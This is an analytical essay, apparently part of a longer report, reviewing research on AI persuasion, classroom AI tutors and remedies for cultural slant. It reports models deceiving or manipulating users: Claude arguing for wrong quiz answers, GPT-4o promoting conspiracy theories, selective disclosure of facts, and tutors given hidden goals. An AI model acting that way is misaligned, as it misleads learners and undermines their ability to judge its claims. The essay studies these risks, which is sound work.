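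This is encouraging, but people had to know some of the answers to notice that Claude was misleading them. A pupil who is new to a subject will catch fewer mistakes, and if a tutor rarely misleads, even a knowledgeable pupil will have few chances to notice.

### Dense facts and their accuracy

Claude wrote about 70 words per question, while the human persuaders wrote 14. Longer messages can include more facts, which seem to be the main source of a model's influence, though length alone may not persuade people.

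Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested how well 19 models could persuade 76,977 British adults on 707 political issues. *Science* later published the study. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation with a model. The researchers told the model either to use one of eight strategies or simply to be as persuasive as it could.

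With the simple instruction, the model moved people by 8.3 points. When told to provide facts and evidence, it moved them by 10.6 points, more than with any other strategy. Reframing the issue in moral terms was less persuasive than the simple instruction, as was "deep canvassing", a technique that campaigners use to draw out people's own experiences. Across the strategies, each extra fact-checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

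Other methods mattered less than many people had feared. Giving the model information about the user, such as their age, politics or reasons for their opinion, added only about 0.4 points. Training with ten times as much computing power added about 1.6 points. In a cheaper method, a second model predicted which of at least 12 draft replies would change the user's mind most, and sent that one. This raised the effect of a small open version of Llama from about 6 points to 9, matching a version of GPT-4o, a far larger model. A group could therefore build a persuasive tutor without the resources of a leading AI company.

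Hackenburg and colleagues found that the methods that made models more persuasive also made their claims less accurate, even though facts persuade partly because people expect them to be true. Accuracy may fall because a model that has to keep producing supporting claims eventually runs out of true ones.

This trade-off may not be inevitable. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, tested newer models and found that some were more accurate on average than human persuaders and others much less accurate. But people could hardly tell how accurate a persuader was. The share of a persuader's claims that were false had almost no correlation (0.05) with people's sense that their partner had lied or made things up. People's feeling that they had learned a lot was also associated as strongly with false claims as with true ones.

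That may be the most worrying result in these experiments for learners, because students often judge a study session by how much they feel they have learned, and this feeling apparently doesn't depend on whether the information was true.

### Models against human persuaders

Whether models persuade better than people depends heavily on which models and people researchers compare. Across seven studies with 17,422 participants, Hölbling and colleagues found that models and people were about equally persuasive on average. The average difference was 0.02 on a scale much like Cohen's d, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.09.

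The results varied widely, though, and the average combined quite different experiments. The quiz was one of the seven studies, but seven of the twelve comparisons used a single written message, often from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. Hölbling and colleagues found signs that models did better in conversations, but they warn that they had too few results to be sure. In the same analysis, GPT-3 also came out as more persuasive than GPT-4, which is implausible.

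Their search ended in May 2025, and newer models are now clearly more persuasive than people in written conversations. In the 2026 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues paid 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, to research their topics in advance and compete for prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters moved people by 8.3 points on the 100-point scale, and AI moved them by 4.6 points more. AI also beat professional canvassers and the winners of an online persuasion tournament.

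The debaters then spent eight hours with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have written at each point in their old conversations. They narrowed the gap but didn't close it. When the researchers slowed the AI down and limited its messages to about 50 words instead of almost 300, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and the AI did no better than the coached debaters.

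Liu and colleagues had suspected that Claude was more persuasive than people partly because it sounded certain, since it used words such as "completely" and "definitely" more often. In the later experiments, AI used such words less often than people and was still more persuasive. The quantity of information therefore looks like the better explanation, although the limits also made the AI's messages shorter and slower.

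These experiments don't show that a chatbot would persuade pupils better than their teacher would. The human persuaders were strangers who had to type, whereas a teacher can speak, draw on the board and build trust over a year.

### When changing someone's mind helps them

If models persuade mainly with facts, their influence could make people more autonomous, because someone who gives up a false belief after seeing good evidence has gained a reason they can assess. The best-known example is a 2024 experiment in which conversations with AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories, with a Cohen's d of about 0.8 to 1.2.

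Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, investigated why this works with 2,193 American adults. Each person described a conspiracy theory they believed, gave their evidence for it and rated how confident they were. An AI then replied to their reasons. The researchers changed one feature of the conversation at a time:

- They told people in advance that the AI would try to change their minds.
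- They presented the conversation as a debate.
- They told the AI to inform people instead of persuading them.
- They halved the length of its replies.
- They replaced the conversation with one message tailored to the person's reasons.

The AI still reduced belief in every case. The effect weakened substantially only when the AI was told to persuade people without evidence or arguments.

The result for a single message seems to conflict with the British experiments, in which conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a written message. This may be because only Costello and colleagues' messages were tailored to the reader's reasons. A good reply to someone's own argument may matter more than exchanging several messages.

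The first change matters most for the debate about manipulation. Susser and colleagues define manipulation as hidden influence, which would not cover an AI that changes minds after announcing its aim. Warnings about a biased autocomplete tool didn't reduce its influence either. People may keep changing their minds after a warning because the reasons are good, or because they can't resist the influence. To tell which, we have to look at the content of the model's messages.

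The same method also works for falsehoods. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 2,724 Americans to discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o. A version without its usual safeguards was as effective at raising belief in the theory as at lowering it, and the standard version had very similar effects. People rated the AI more positively when it promoted the theory than when it argued against it, and their trust in AI increased more.

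These results limit what we can conclude from the optimistic ones, but don't refute them. A conversation full of evidence helps a learner if the evidence is true and fairly chosen, and the learner's own reaction is not a reliable sign of either.

### Persuading by choosing what to reveal

Even true facts can lead someone to a choice they would reject if they knew more. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, built a game around this problem. A persuader knows everything about three policy proposals, while the other player knows only some of the facts. The researchers designed the game so that:

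- With the facts they start with, the other player prefers proposal C.
- If they learned everything, they would prefer B.
- If they learn only two particular facts, they prefer A, which is what the persuader wants.

The persuader therefore has to reveal enough to make A attractive, but not so much that B looks better. A university's chatbot could do much the same to a school leaver choosing between three courses. It might mention that the university's course has low fees and a short commute, but not how many graduates of a rival course find work.

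OpenAI's model o3 persuaded a perfectly rational computer player well when it could see what that player knew and wanted. It did no better than chance when it had to find this out by asking questions. But o3 was better than human persuaders at persuading human players, most clearly when it could see what the players knew and wanted. People can be persuaded by style and rhetoric as well as facts, so the model didn't need to understand them very well.

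A study tool can see which topics a student has covered, what they got wrong and what they plan to study next, which may give it an advantage that o3 lacked in the harder version of the game. In the British experiments, personal information added little to persuasion, but those models could argue from any fact about a public issue. Knowing what a student hasn't learned could matter more when a tool is choosing what to leave out.

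### Who could give a study tool a hidden goal

Several parties can give a study tool a goal. The company that trains the model can reward certain answers in post-training. A second company may build the tutor from that model, and it writes the hidden instructions that go with every question a pupil asks. A school or ministry that buys the tutor may be able to add its own instructions, and a sponsor could pay any of these parties to add a goal.

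The DeepMind experiments suggest how little this would take. The instructions for the version of Gemini with only a goal didn't tell it to manipulate anyone, and they told it not to deceive. Someone inspecting them might consider them quite harmless. A similar instruction for a tutor could be as ordinary as "encourage pupils to continue with our advanced course".

Built-in safeguards may have limited Gemini's influence on health choices, but they didn't stop GPT-4o from promoting conspiracy theories or Claude from arguing for wrong answers in the quiz. Developers have released several generations of models since then, and some may refuse such instructions more often. Those models would still need a way to distinguish a tutor promoting one economic theory from a tutor teaching it.

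Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even if everyone had equal access to persuasive AI, its suppliers could gain power by deciding which positions their models will argue for. In a school that uses one AI tutor for every subject, no rival campaign would argue the other side, so pupils would have to hear it from a teacher, a parent or a book.

### What happens after the conversation

Most of the influence fades. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. In the 2026 experiments, AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after five to ten months, while the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable.

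These follow-ups give a rough idea of how much of a shift lasts, which the experiments on summaries and autocomplete couldn't. If a tutor argued for the same view once a month, moved the student by 10 points each time, and 40% of the accumulated shift remained a month later, the total would level off at about 17 points. Daily conversations could add up to much more, because less of the shift would fade between them. But the tenth conversation may well persuade less than the first, and no experiment has tested this over a school year.

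The average also doesn't show how much people differ. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked Americans for their opinion after every message from GPT-5. About half barely changed their opinion. The others changed theirs substantially early in the conversation, then went part of the way back. A small average shift in a class could therefore mean that some pupils had changed their minds completely and others not at all.

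### Paid adults and real pupils

Pupils might be easier to persuade than the adults in these experiments. In the 2026 experiments, AI's lead over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. Pupils usually know little about a topic when they begin to study it, and they may assume that their school has checked an AI tool it gives them. They also can't always choose to stop using it.

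There are also reasons to expect the opposite. The adults were paid to take part, and in the 2026 experiments a typical conversation lasted 14 minutes. A bored 15-year-old might copy the first sentence that answers the homework question and ignore the rest. Pupils also talk to classmates and teachers, who may contradict the tutor. We can't tell from the experiments which of these differences matters more, because none of the experiments were done with children in a classroom.

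Researchers can't simply repeat these persuasion experiments in schools. Akbulut and colleagues used invented funds and supplements so that nobody would suffer real harm, then explained the deception in a video and tested whether people had understood it. A year-long experiment that secretly steered pupils' views would be much harder to justify. Researchers could instead assign pupils to a tutor that openly argues for one side or to one that presents several.

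They would also have to measure something other than opinions. A pupil who moves from 40 to 70 on an opinion scale may have understood a good argument, or may have given in because the argument was long. To help tell the difference, researchers could ask pupils to explain the best case against their new view and to say what evidence would change their mind. The large persuasion experiments recorded how far people's opinions moved, but did not test whether people could answer either question.

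## Studies of students using AI in class

Classroom trials mostly measure what students can do, often in mathematics, whereas persuasion experiments measure what people believe after talking to a model. The trials are therefore better evidence about understanding than about beliefs or choices. In the most useful ones, students use the AI and then take a final test without it.

### Practice with help, tests without it

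Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) ran a randomised trial at a large high school in Turkey, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. Nearly 1,000 students in about fifty classes had four 90-minute mathematics sessions in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Knowledge at Wharton, from the business school where some of the researchers work, describes three groups. One practised with GPT Base, a chatbot much like the ChatGPT of the time. Another used GPT Tutor, which had input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. The control group had no AI.

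All three groups then took a test on the same topics without AI. KQED's *Kids Who Use ChatGPT as a Study Assistant Do Worse on Tests* gives the results relative to the control group:

| Help during practice | Practice problems solved correctly | Score on the later test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT Base | 48% more | 17% lower |
| GPT Tutor | 127% more | About the same |

These percentages are relative to the control group's results. If the control group had solved 30 of 100 practice problems and scored 60 on the test, the GPT Base group would have solved about 44 and scored 50, and the GPT Tutor group would have solved 68 and scored 60.

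A teacher who saw only the practice scores would have concluded that both chatbots were working well. The students could easily have thought so too, since most of us judge whether we understand something by whether we get problems right.

The harm from GPT Base was unrelated to slanted answers. Students often ask a general chatbot for the answer and so miss the practice. This is a separate way for them to lose autonomy, and the evidence for it is stronger than the evidence that slanted answers change what pupils believe, but it comes from mathematics. In an interview with FutureEd about a June 2026 working paper, *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, the researcher Rismanchian raised the reasonable but still unconfirmed concern that the same "cognitive surrender" might be happening in writing and science.

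GPT Tutor removed the harm but produced no benefit, even though it more than doubled the number of correct answers in practice. A longer trial with younger pupils suggests that low use may be another problem for tutors that withhold answers. *Turning Errors into Successes* (Asher, Cao and Carvalho, 2026) summarises this two-year randomised trial, in which Oreopoulos and Low studied Khanmigo, the AI tutor of the education charity Khan Academy, in 18 middle schools. Nearly every pupil tried it, but the median pupil messaged it on only a third of practice days and used it in 17% of the sessions in which they made mistakes. Only 14.5% of pupils' messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

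Standardised test scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 53rd. Khan Academy's exercises without generative AI raise scores by about 0.10 standard deviations at the same level of use. Human tutoring raises them by about 0.32, enough to move the same pupil to about the 63rd percentile.

Low use also matters for the argument about slanted answers, which assumes that learners rely on the model. A pupil who ignores the school's AI tutor won't be influenced by its slant, but may well ask ChatGPT about history at home.

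Asher and colleagues then tested a tutor that people couldn't ignore. They taught 400 American adults to write equations for problems about fences. Some participants saw only the correct answer after each attempt, some also read a standard explanation, and some got an extra explanation of their own mistake from a language model. The rest talked with the model, which asked questions until they found the answer themselves. The researchers had predicted that these conversations would take much longer and teach people no more than the explanations did.

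They were right about the time, which nearly doubled. But people corrected 64% of their errors during the conversations, and on test questions like those they had practised, they scored 0.24 standard deviations higher than people who had read explanations. The personalised explanations had no detectable advantage over the standard one.

A tutor may help most by making people do the work themselves. Participants had less say over when they got help but were better able to manage without it afterward, which is hard to reconcile with the view that autonomy means being left alone. They were paid adults with an average age of 40, and the session took about 20 minutes, so I wouldn't assume that 13-year-olds would accept the same approach for a term.

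### A tutor with a person checking every message

The most favourable classroom result comes from a trial with 165 pupils aged 13 to 15 in five British secondary schools. Google's LearnLM team and the mathematics platform Eedi report the trial in *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025). LearnLM is a Google model trained further for teaching.

When a pupil got the first question in a unit wrong, the platform offered help. It randomly assigned pupils to either written hints or a chat with a tutor. It then randomly assigned each chat to either a human tutor alone or LearnLM supervised by a human tutor, who read every message and could change it before the pupil saw it. LearnLM had the question, the pupil's wrong answer and an explanation of the likely misconception.

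| Outcome | Written hints | Human tutor | LearnLM with a human supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Got the same question right on the second try | 65.4% | 91.2% | 93.0% |
| Got any later question in the unit right | 86.8% | 94.9% | 95.4% |
| Got the first question of the next unit right | 56.2% | 60.7% | 66.2% |

The last row matters most for independence, because pupils had to answer a new question without help. LearnLM's lead over human tutors was 5.5 percentage points, with a 95% credible interval from −1.4 to +12.4. (A credible interval is the range that contains the true value with 95% probability, given the data and the researchers' statistical model.) If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, an interval that wide implies a standard deviation of about 3.5 points, and the probability that LearnLM really was better is

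$$\Phi\left(\frac{5.5}{3.5}\right) \approx 0.94$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is again the share of a standard bell curve below $z$. The researchers' own figure is 93.6%. That makes LearnLM a good bet, but the real advantage could be anything from nothing to 12 points. The next unit also came soon afterwards, so the trial doesn't tell us what pupils remembered a month later.

The 17 supervising tutors approved about three-quarters of LearnLM's 3,617 drafts unchanged. They later reviewed their edits and found no harmful content and only five factual errors, about one in 700 messages. Of the drafts they changed, 44% needed a different pace. LearnLM tended to keep asking questions after pupils had the answer and wanted to leave, and one tutor described pupils who became so frustrated that they lost interest. Because tutors reviewed and edited the drafts, the trial can't show how pupils would have done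 with LearnLM alone.

We also can't apply the error count to other subjects, because the model had the equivalent of an answer key for each question, and nobody can write one for the causes of the Seattle strike. A draft that attributed the strike entirely to low pay might contain no factual errors, and a supervisor who had learned the same explanation at school would probably approve it.

### What researchers count as independence

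Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of LLM Effects on Students Across Qualification, Socialisation, and Subjectification*, combined 133 studies that compared students who used LLMs with students who didn't. They sorted the outcomes by three purposes of education that the philosopher Gert Biesta distinguishes:

- Qualification means gaining knowledge and skills.
- Socialisation means becoming part of a social, cultural or political community, including taking on its norms and values.
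- Subjectification means becoming an independent person who takes positions and makes choices of their own.

The effects on qualification were strong, particularly when the model acted as a tutor over a longer period. The effects on socialisation varied more. Subjectification improved only in small, long-term studies, and Huang and colleagues call these gains fragile.

The categories are much broader than the measurements behind them, so this is weaker evidence about autonomy than it first appears. For socialisation, Huang and colleagues counted measures such as willingness to communicate and participation in group discussions. A class could score highly on both even if every student took on the same foreign assumptions from a chatbot, although Biesta's definition of socialisation plainly covers that kind of influence.

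The measures of subjectification have a similar problem. They include confidence in one's own ability, self-regulated learning strategies, motivation, interest and enjoyment. Good study habits probably help students think for themselves, but a student can enjoy history, plan her revision well and feel confident without ever encountering a second explanation of the war she is studying. So even a large improvement in subjectification wouldn't show that students were aware of real alternatives.

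Huang and colleagues also write that nine of the ten earlier meta-analyses they compared looked only at qualification, but their own summary table lists motivation, engagement or other subjectification outcomes for six of the ten. None of the ten covered socialisation, so they did neglect social and cultural outcomes. The new analysis is also culturally limited because it includes only studies in English.

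Questionnaires about autonomy usually measure how autonomous people feel. Vu, Shi and Hsu (2026), in *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?*, had 27 computing students discuss Python code with two tutors, one described as human and the other as an AI. The same person typed the replies for both. Students rated the supposed human slightly higher for supporting their autonomy, but the difference could easily be due to chance. In the psychological theory behind the questionnaire, a tutor supports autonomy by avoiding controlling language, asking for students' views and offering meaningful choices. A sycophantic chatbot could do all of this while agreeing with whatever the student already thought.

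### When chatbots ignore the teacher

Lecturers increasingly build their own chatbots by writing instructions in ordinary language, which could give them some control over the model's standpoint. For example, a history lecturer might instruct a chatbot to ask for the student's own explanation before presenting two rival ones.

*EduWild* (Liu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) studied how well chatbots deployed by lecturers follow instructions. The researchers collected 900 conversations between adult users and 35 of these chatbots, mostly deployed for students, between February 2025 and July 2026. They used a language model to look for 29 kinds of failure in each conversation, after checking its coding against human coding.

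The chatbots skipped a step that the instructions required in 53.8% of conversations. They overloaded users with information or questions in 37.1%, and failed to explain what they could help with in 33.4%. Incorrect content appeared in 10.1%. Five chatbots accounted for more than half of the conversations, so these figures may depend a good deal on five lecturers' instructions.

The 10.1% is a share of conversations, whereas LearnLM's error rate of about 0.1% is a share of messages, so the two are not directly comparable. A typical conversation had seven messages, of which perhaps three or four came from the chatbot. An error rate of 3% per reply would put an error in about 10% of such conversations. That rate is still much higher than LearnLM's, although the subjects, models and definitions of an error all differed.

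These results make me doubt that a lecturer can fix a narrow model just by telling it to include other views. If a chatbot skips a required step in half of its conversations, it may also skip the rival explanation of the strike. The same weakness might occasionally protect students from a school that instructs the chatbot to slant its answers.

Records like these are less useful for detecting the slant itself. The 29 failures fall into four groups: facts, the flow of the conversation, the diagnosis of what a student knows, and teaching method. Liu and colleagues judged the chatbots largely by what each lecturer had asked for. By that standard, a chatbot that gave a one-sided account at a lecturer's request would have succeeded.

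### Whether students notice

Researchers sometimes plant errors in AI conversations to study how students react, because the errors in real conversations aren't labeled. Ozturk, Rajapaksha and colleagues (2026), in *How Children Design and Reason about Trustworthy AI Chatbots*, did this with 115 American children aged 8 to 18 who were building their own chatbots.

The children wrote a purpose, a personality and rules for their chatbots, and used sliders to set traits such as how confident they sounded. Another model graded these settings. If it rated them unclear, too general or incoherent, the system rewrote the chatbot's reply to be wrong but just as fluent. Nothing on the screen revealed the grading or the rewriting. The children could send a reply to a separate model for fact-checking or compare two models' answers to the same question.

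The children disagreed about what trustworthy meant. Those aged 10 to 13 made their chatbots sound more confident than those aged 14 to 18 did. Some built chatbots that gave wrong answers on purpose and still called them trustworthy, reasoning that a chatbot does its job if it does what its builder wants. Older students were more likely to expect a trustworthy chatbot to be open about its limits and no more confident than it should be. The younger group had only 24 children and the older group only 15, so the age difference is tentative.

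The younger children's idea of trustworthiness is reasonable, and roughly matches what an engineer means by "reliable". But by that standard, a study tool that reliably carried out a sponsor's hidden goal would also be trustworthy, and a child who thinks this way has little reason to ask whose goal the tool serves.

I also worry that the children may have learned that careful instructions make a chatbot truthful, because the system stopped planting errors once a child's instructions were good enough. Careful instructions help, but they can't supply an account that was never in the training data.

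A planted error is also easier to catch than an answer that doesn't fit the student's own setting. Students can find the error by checking a book, but they may have only their own experience to tell them that an answer doesn't fit, and on some subjects they have none. A pupil in Dhaka who asks what children eat at school and reads about pizza and chocolate milk will see the problem at once. If she asks what causes strikes and gets an answer that fits only American labour law, she may have nothing to compare it with.

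Interviewers who ask students whether an answer suits their country tell them what to look for. Researchers could test this better by giving students in, say, Dhaka or Lagos a mix of a model's default answers and answers that local teachers had written, asking them to use both in an essay, and recording what they changed before anyone mentioned culture. Some students would probably notice that the foreign examples didn't fit and adapt them without thinking of them as biased, which a survey question could miss.

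### Grok in El Salvador's schools

El Salvador is putting AI tutors into its whole public school system. In December, five months after Grok's antisemitic posts, xAI (2025) announced that it would bring Grok to more than 5,000 schools and over a million students within two years.

Grok is only part of El Salvador's wider reform. The reform began with ten schools in 2024 and had reached about 1,000 by October 2026, according to Estrategia & Negocios' *El Salvador lleva la IA a 1.000 escuelas para transformar el aprendizaje* (2026). Two other companies, Kira Learning and I Hate Flying Bugs, are helping to develop the tools, according to El Salvador in English's *How El Salvador Is Using AI Tutors to Transform Public Education* (2026). In March 2026, the World Bank (2026) approved a programme to support teaching and technology in grades 2 to 11. President Nayib Bukele wants the reform in every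 public school by early 2028.

#### The pilot's test scores

In September 2026, Bukele announced that students in 171 pilot schools had matched the averages of Germany and Sweden in reading, mathematics and science. The pilot had run for just over a year, and students had taken the test, PISA for Schools, in June, according to Minero (2026), in *Nayib Bukele asegura que escuelas con tutores de IA alcanzaron el nivel*. A few days later, the OECD published the national results, in which El Salvador averaged 346 points in mathematics, 366 in reading and 385 in science. *El Salvador’s Ministry of Education Presents PISA 2025 Results* (El Salvador in English, 2026) swaps the mathematics and science scores, but the gains it reports since 2022, three points in mathematics and 12 in science, fit the country's earlier scores of 343 and 373 only in the order given here.

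Germany averaged 475 in mathematics in 2022, the year Bukele used for comparison. If the pilot schools matched that, they were about 130 points ahead of El Salvador as a whole. The OECD's rule of thumb is that students gain about 20 points in a year of schooling, so the lead would equal more than six years of schooling. I find it very hard to believe that a programme can produce that lead in just over one year, with or without AI. Much of the gap probably existed before the tutors arrived.

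Bukele concedes part of this. *Bukele sale al paso de críticas y defiende la reforma educativa* (Carranza, 2026) reports that the schools were not a representative sample because they already had suitable buildings, internet connections and communities willing to take part. *Presidente Bukele aclara resultados de PISA for Schools* (Diario La Página, 2026) adds that Bukele acknowledged a selection effect but argued that the government can create the same conditions elsewhere. The government can certainly install internet connections, but finding willing parents and teachers may be harder.

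Another problem is that the 171 schools had only 1,198 test takers, about seven per school, so the result depends heavily on how those students were chosen.

Even a fair comparison with other schools wouldn't isolate the tutors' effect, because the pilot also brought training, equipment and support for teachers. Teachers' attendance also rose. El Salvador in English (2026) reports that Bukele accepts that separating these causes would need a different experimental design. We can't credit Grok in particular either, because the pilot started before the agreement with xAI.

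The government could still run a proper experiment. Thousands of schools are waiting to join, and choosing by lottery which go first would make the later ones a fair comparison group. Giving some schools everything except the AI tutors would show what the tutors add.

#### Who decides what the tutor teaches

In its announcement, xAI promised tutoring that follows the curriculum and said it was developing the system and new datasets with the government. It didn't specify who would write the tutor's instructions or approve its answers. The Tico Times' *Bukele and Elon Musk Bring Grok AI to El Salvador Public Schools* (2025) notes that xAI gave no technical details and that Bukele's school reforms also include a ban on inclusive language. Since the government already regulates teachers' wording, it could easily want to regulate the tutor's wording too.

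Suppose a 15-year-old asks the tutor why murders have fallen so far in El Salvador. The government credits its campaign against the gangs, and it would be strange to leave that out. Human rights groups would add that the police have arrested many people without good evidence. The tutor could give only the government's explanation, include the criticism as well, or decline to discuss politics. xAI, the ministry or another supplier could be responsible for that choice. All three answers might be equally easy to read, so a pupil's scores in reading, mathematics and science wouldn't show which kind they had been getting.

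## Trials of remedies and the rules that apply

If an AI tutor gave Salvadoran pupils only the government's explanation for the fall in murders, a developer could rewrite the tutor's instructions or retrain the model. Pupils could learn how such tools work, a teacher could ask the class for its own explanations first, and a government could pass a law. Researchers have tried most of these remedies, but they usually measured either the model's answers or people's behaviour. None of the trials here traced a remedy's effect from the model's answers to what learners understand.

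### Telling the model where a student is from

Cultural prompting tries to reduce the slant itself. It brought GPT-4o closer to most countries in the study by Tao and colleagues, but further from some. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, tested whether the wording of the prompt matters. They put 101 questions from the World Values Survey to four models, in seven languages and for 13 countries. Each question came in four versions:

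- the question alone, in a language that people in the country speak
- the question after a sentence such as "I am from Kenya"
- the question with an instruction to answer as if from Kenya
- the question with a request to predict how someone from Kenya would answer

They scored each version by how much closer it brought the model to people in the country:

$$\text{improvement} = d(B,H) - d(R,H)$$

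Here $B$ is the model's answer to the plain English question, $R$ is its answer to the new version, and $H$ is the pattern of people's answers. The distance $d$ runs from 0 to 1. If it falls from 0.34 to 0.27, the improvement is 0.07.

| Model | Language only | "I am from..." | Answer as if from the country | Predict a person's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
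| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Even the best results closed only about a fifth of the gap. Gemini's result is also less impressive than it looks, because the model gave a usable answer to only 79% of the prediction prompts. The statement "I am from Kenya", which a student would most naturally write, barely improved GPT-5.4's results and made Qwen's slightly worse.

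The prompts worked best on religion and worst on trust in institutions and democracy. For example, GPT-5.4 missed the unusually high trust that people in China report. The prompts also helped little with Britain, Canada and the United States, perhaps because models handle large, well-known contrasts better than small ones. Choosing a regional model didn't solve the problem either. When Jais, a small model built for Arabic, predicted how people in three Arab countries would answer, its predictions ended up further from their actual answers, while those of all four larger models got closer.

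A student could still use the prediction prompt to find an alternative answer. If she asks a chatbot whether to leave her degree and then asks how people in her country would answer, she can compare the two replies. But if a tutor made the same prediction without telling her and based its advice on it, it would just repeat local opinion to her.

### Prompts written by a program

Developers can also have software search for a better prompt. Eren, Michalak and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Programming for Cultural Bias and Alignment of Large Language Models*, did this for five open models, using the ten questions and two-axis map from the study by Tao and colleagues:

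1. One model proposes several versions of an instruction to answer as a citizen of a given country.
2. The model being corrected answers the ten questions with each version, for a set of training countries.
3. The software keeps the version with the smallest average distance between the model and people in those countries.
4. The researchers test that version on countries that the software hasn't used.

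The most successful search method gave these average distances:

| Model | No country named | Handwritten prompt | Optimised prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.22 | 0.97 | 1.35 |
| Llama 4 | 2.82 | 2.01 | 0.82 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 3.09 | 2.01 | 1.50 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 2.79 | 1.69 | 1.37 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 3.15 | 1.78 | 1.36 |

The optimised prompt beat the handwritten one for four of the five models, sometimes by a lot. But the test used new countries with the same ten questions, so the software may have improved the answers to those questions without making the model better at explaining a strike or a marriage custom. Eren and colleagues also found that some prompts improved the average while worsening results for particular countries, so a ministry that looked only at the average could buy a tutor that had become less suitable for its own pupils.

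### One answer for a whole country

Using a model to represent a country's people can hide the disagreements among them. The World Values Survey asks people how important God is in their lives, from 1 to 10. Among American men aged 30 to 49 with a medium level of education, 37% chose 10 and the rest were spread widely over the scale. When Czolgowski and Iyasele had the Polish model Bielik answer as such a man 100 times, it answered 5 about 90% of the time. A student who relied on Bielik would think these men were mostly lukewarm about religion, when many are devout and others aren't religious at all.

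The prompting trial couldn't give a model a better score for showing such a division, because each model gave only one answer per prompt. Suppose half of a country's people choose 1 on a four-point scale and half choose 4. An answer of 1 is zero steps from half of the people and three steps from the other half, an average of 1.5. An answer of 2 is one step from half and two steps from the other half, which also averages 1.5. Answers of 3 and 4 get the same score, and a student couldn't learn from any one of these answers that the country is split.

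This matters most to learners who disagree with the majority. A girl in Jordan who tells a chatbot where she lives might get the most common Jordanian view of women's careers and never learn how many Jordanians share her doubts about it. Wedgwood and colleagues warn that even an accurate forecast for a country should not be used to stereotype people from it. A tutor could partly avoid this problem by giving the survey percentages and the main reasons on each side.

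### Retraining on survey answers

Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so users don't have to write a special prompt. Czolgowski and Iyasele tried it on Bielik and on Qwen3-4B, a small Chinese model. They used groups of people from China, the United States and Slovakia. Slovakia stood in for Poland because the latest survey has no Polish data.

For each model, the researchers picked the five groups whose answers it matched worst. They then trained it on those groups' most common answers to questions about politics, work and family, leaving out everything about religion. Bielik's training used 1,180 examples and took under 14 minutes on one processor. Finally, they tested each model on the question about God, so it could improve only by learning something that carried over from other topics.

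Bielik moved closer to the five American groups it had trained on, and its distance from them fell by an average of 16.8%. Qwen moved further from four of its five Chinese groups, and its distance rose by an average of 13.9% across all five. Qwen is much smaller than Bielik and started further from its targets, so the trial can't show why the method failed for it.

The training that improved Bielik also made it match some other groups less well. Training on fairly religious Americans pushed its answers upward for everyone, which brought them closer to Slovaks' answers but further from those of the mostly secular Chinese. The distance grew for 20 of the 23 Chinese groups, and the average increase across all 23 was 50.2%. The five groups that Bielik matched worst were all American before training and all older Chinese people afterwards. The average change across the 58 groups it hadn't trained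 on was too small to distinguish from chance, so a developer who checked only that figure would have missed these side effects.

The trial had only one test question and three countries, so the trade-off could be smaller on other topics. But training a model on each group's most common answer is an odd way to represent people who disagree, because it teaches the model to give the majority view every time.

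Czolgowski and Iyasele describe an alternative called OpinionGPT, which has eleven add-ons for different political, regional, age and gender perspectives and lets the user choose between them. This seems better for a learner's autonomy because the slant is visible and the student can switch. But it could turn each group into a caricature, and a student can choose only from the perspectives the developers thought to include.

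### Teaching people how a model learns

Another approach tries to make people harder to sway, rather than changing the model. In *Train Yourself as an LLM*, Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026) built a game of about 15 minutes in which players take the role of a language model in training. Players predict the next word, imitate example answers and then choose which of two acceptable answers would earn a higher reward. As they play, they see how training can produce stereotypes, emotional appeals and messages tailored to the reader.

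The experiment randomly assigned 274 American adults to play the game or watch a video about the history of AI. Each person then talked with a GPT-4o chatbot that asked for a charity donation, tried to get money for no good reason, or helped them book a hotel while promoting certain "featured" hotels.

People who had played the game were persuaded less often, with an odds ratio of 0.58 ($p = .045$). If half of the people who watched the video gave in, their odds would be 1, and the share of players giving in would be

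$$\frac{0.58}{1+0.58} \approx 37\%$$

The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.35 to 0.96, so the real effect could be large or almost nothing. Participants also knew they wouldn't lose real money, and nobody checked whether the effect lasted until the next day.

It isn't clear why the game worked. Players rated their own AI literacy higher than the other group rated theirs, but people who rated themselves higher were no better at resisting persuasion. The game may have helped by showing examples of manipulation, or by making people more alert than an 11-minute video did. Either effect would be useful, since warnings alone didn't protect people from a biased autocomplete tool.

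The game may also make people resist good advice. Fewer players donated to the charity, although the effect in each scenario is uncertain. A pupil who becomes suspicious of everything a tutor says will dismiss its good arguments too.

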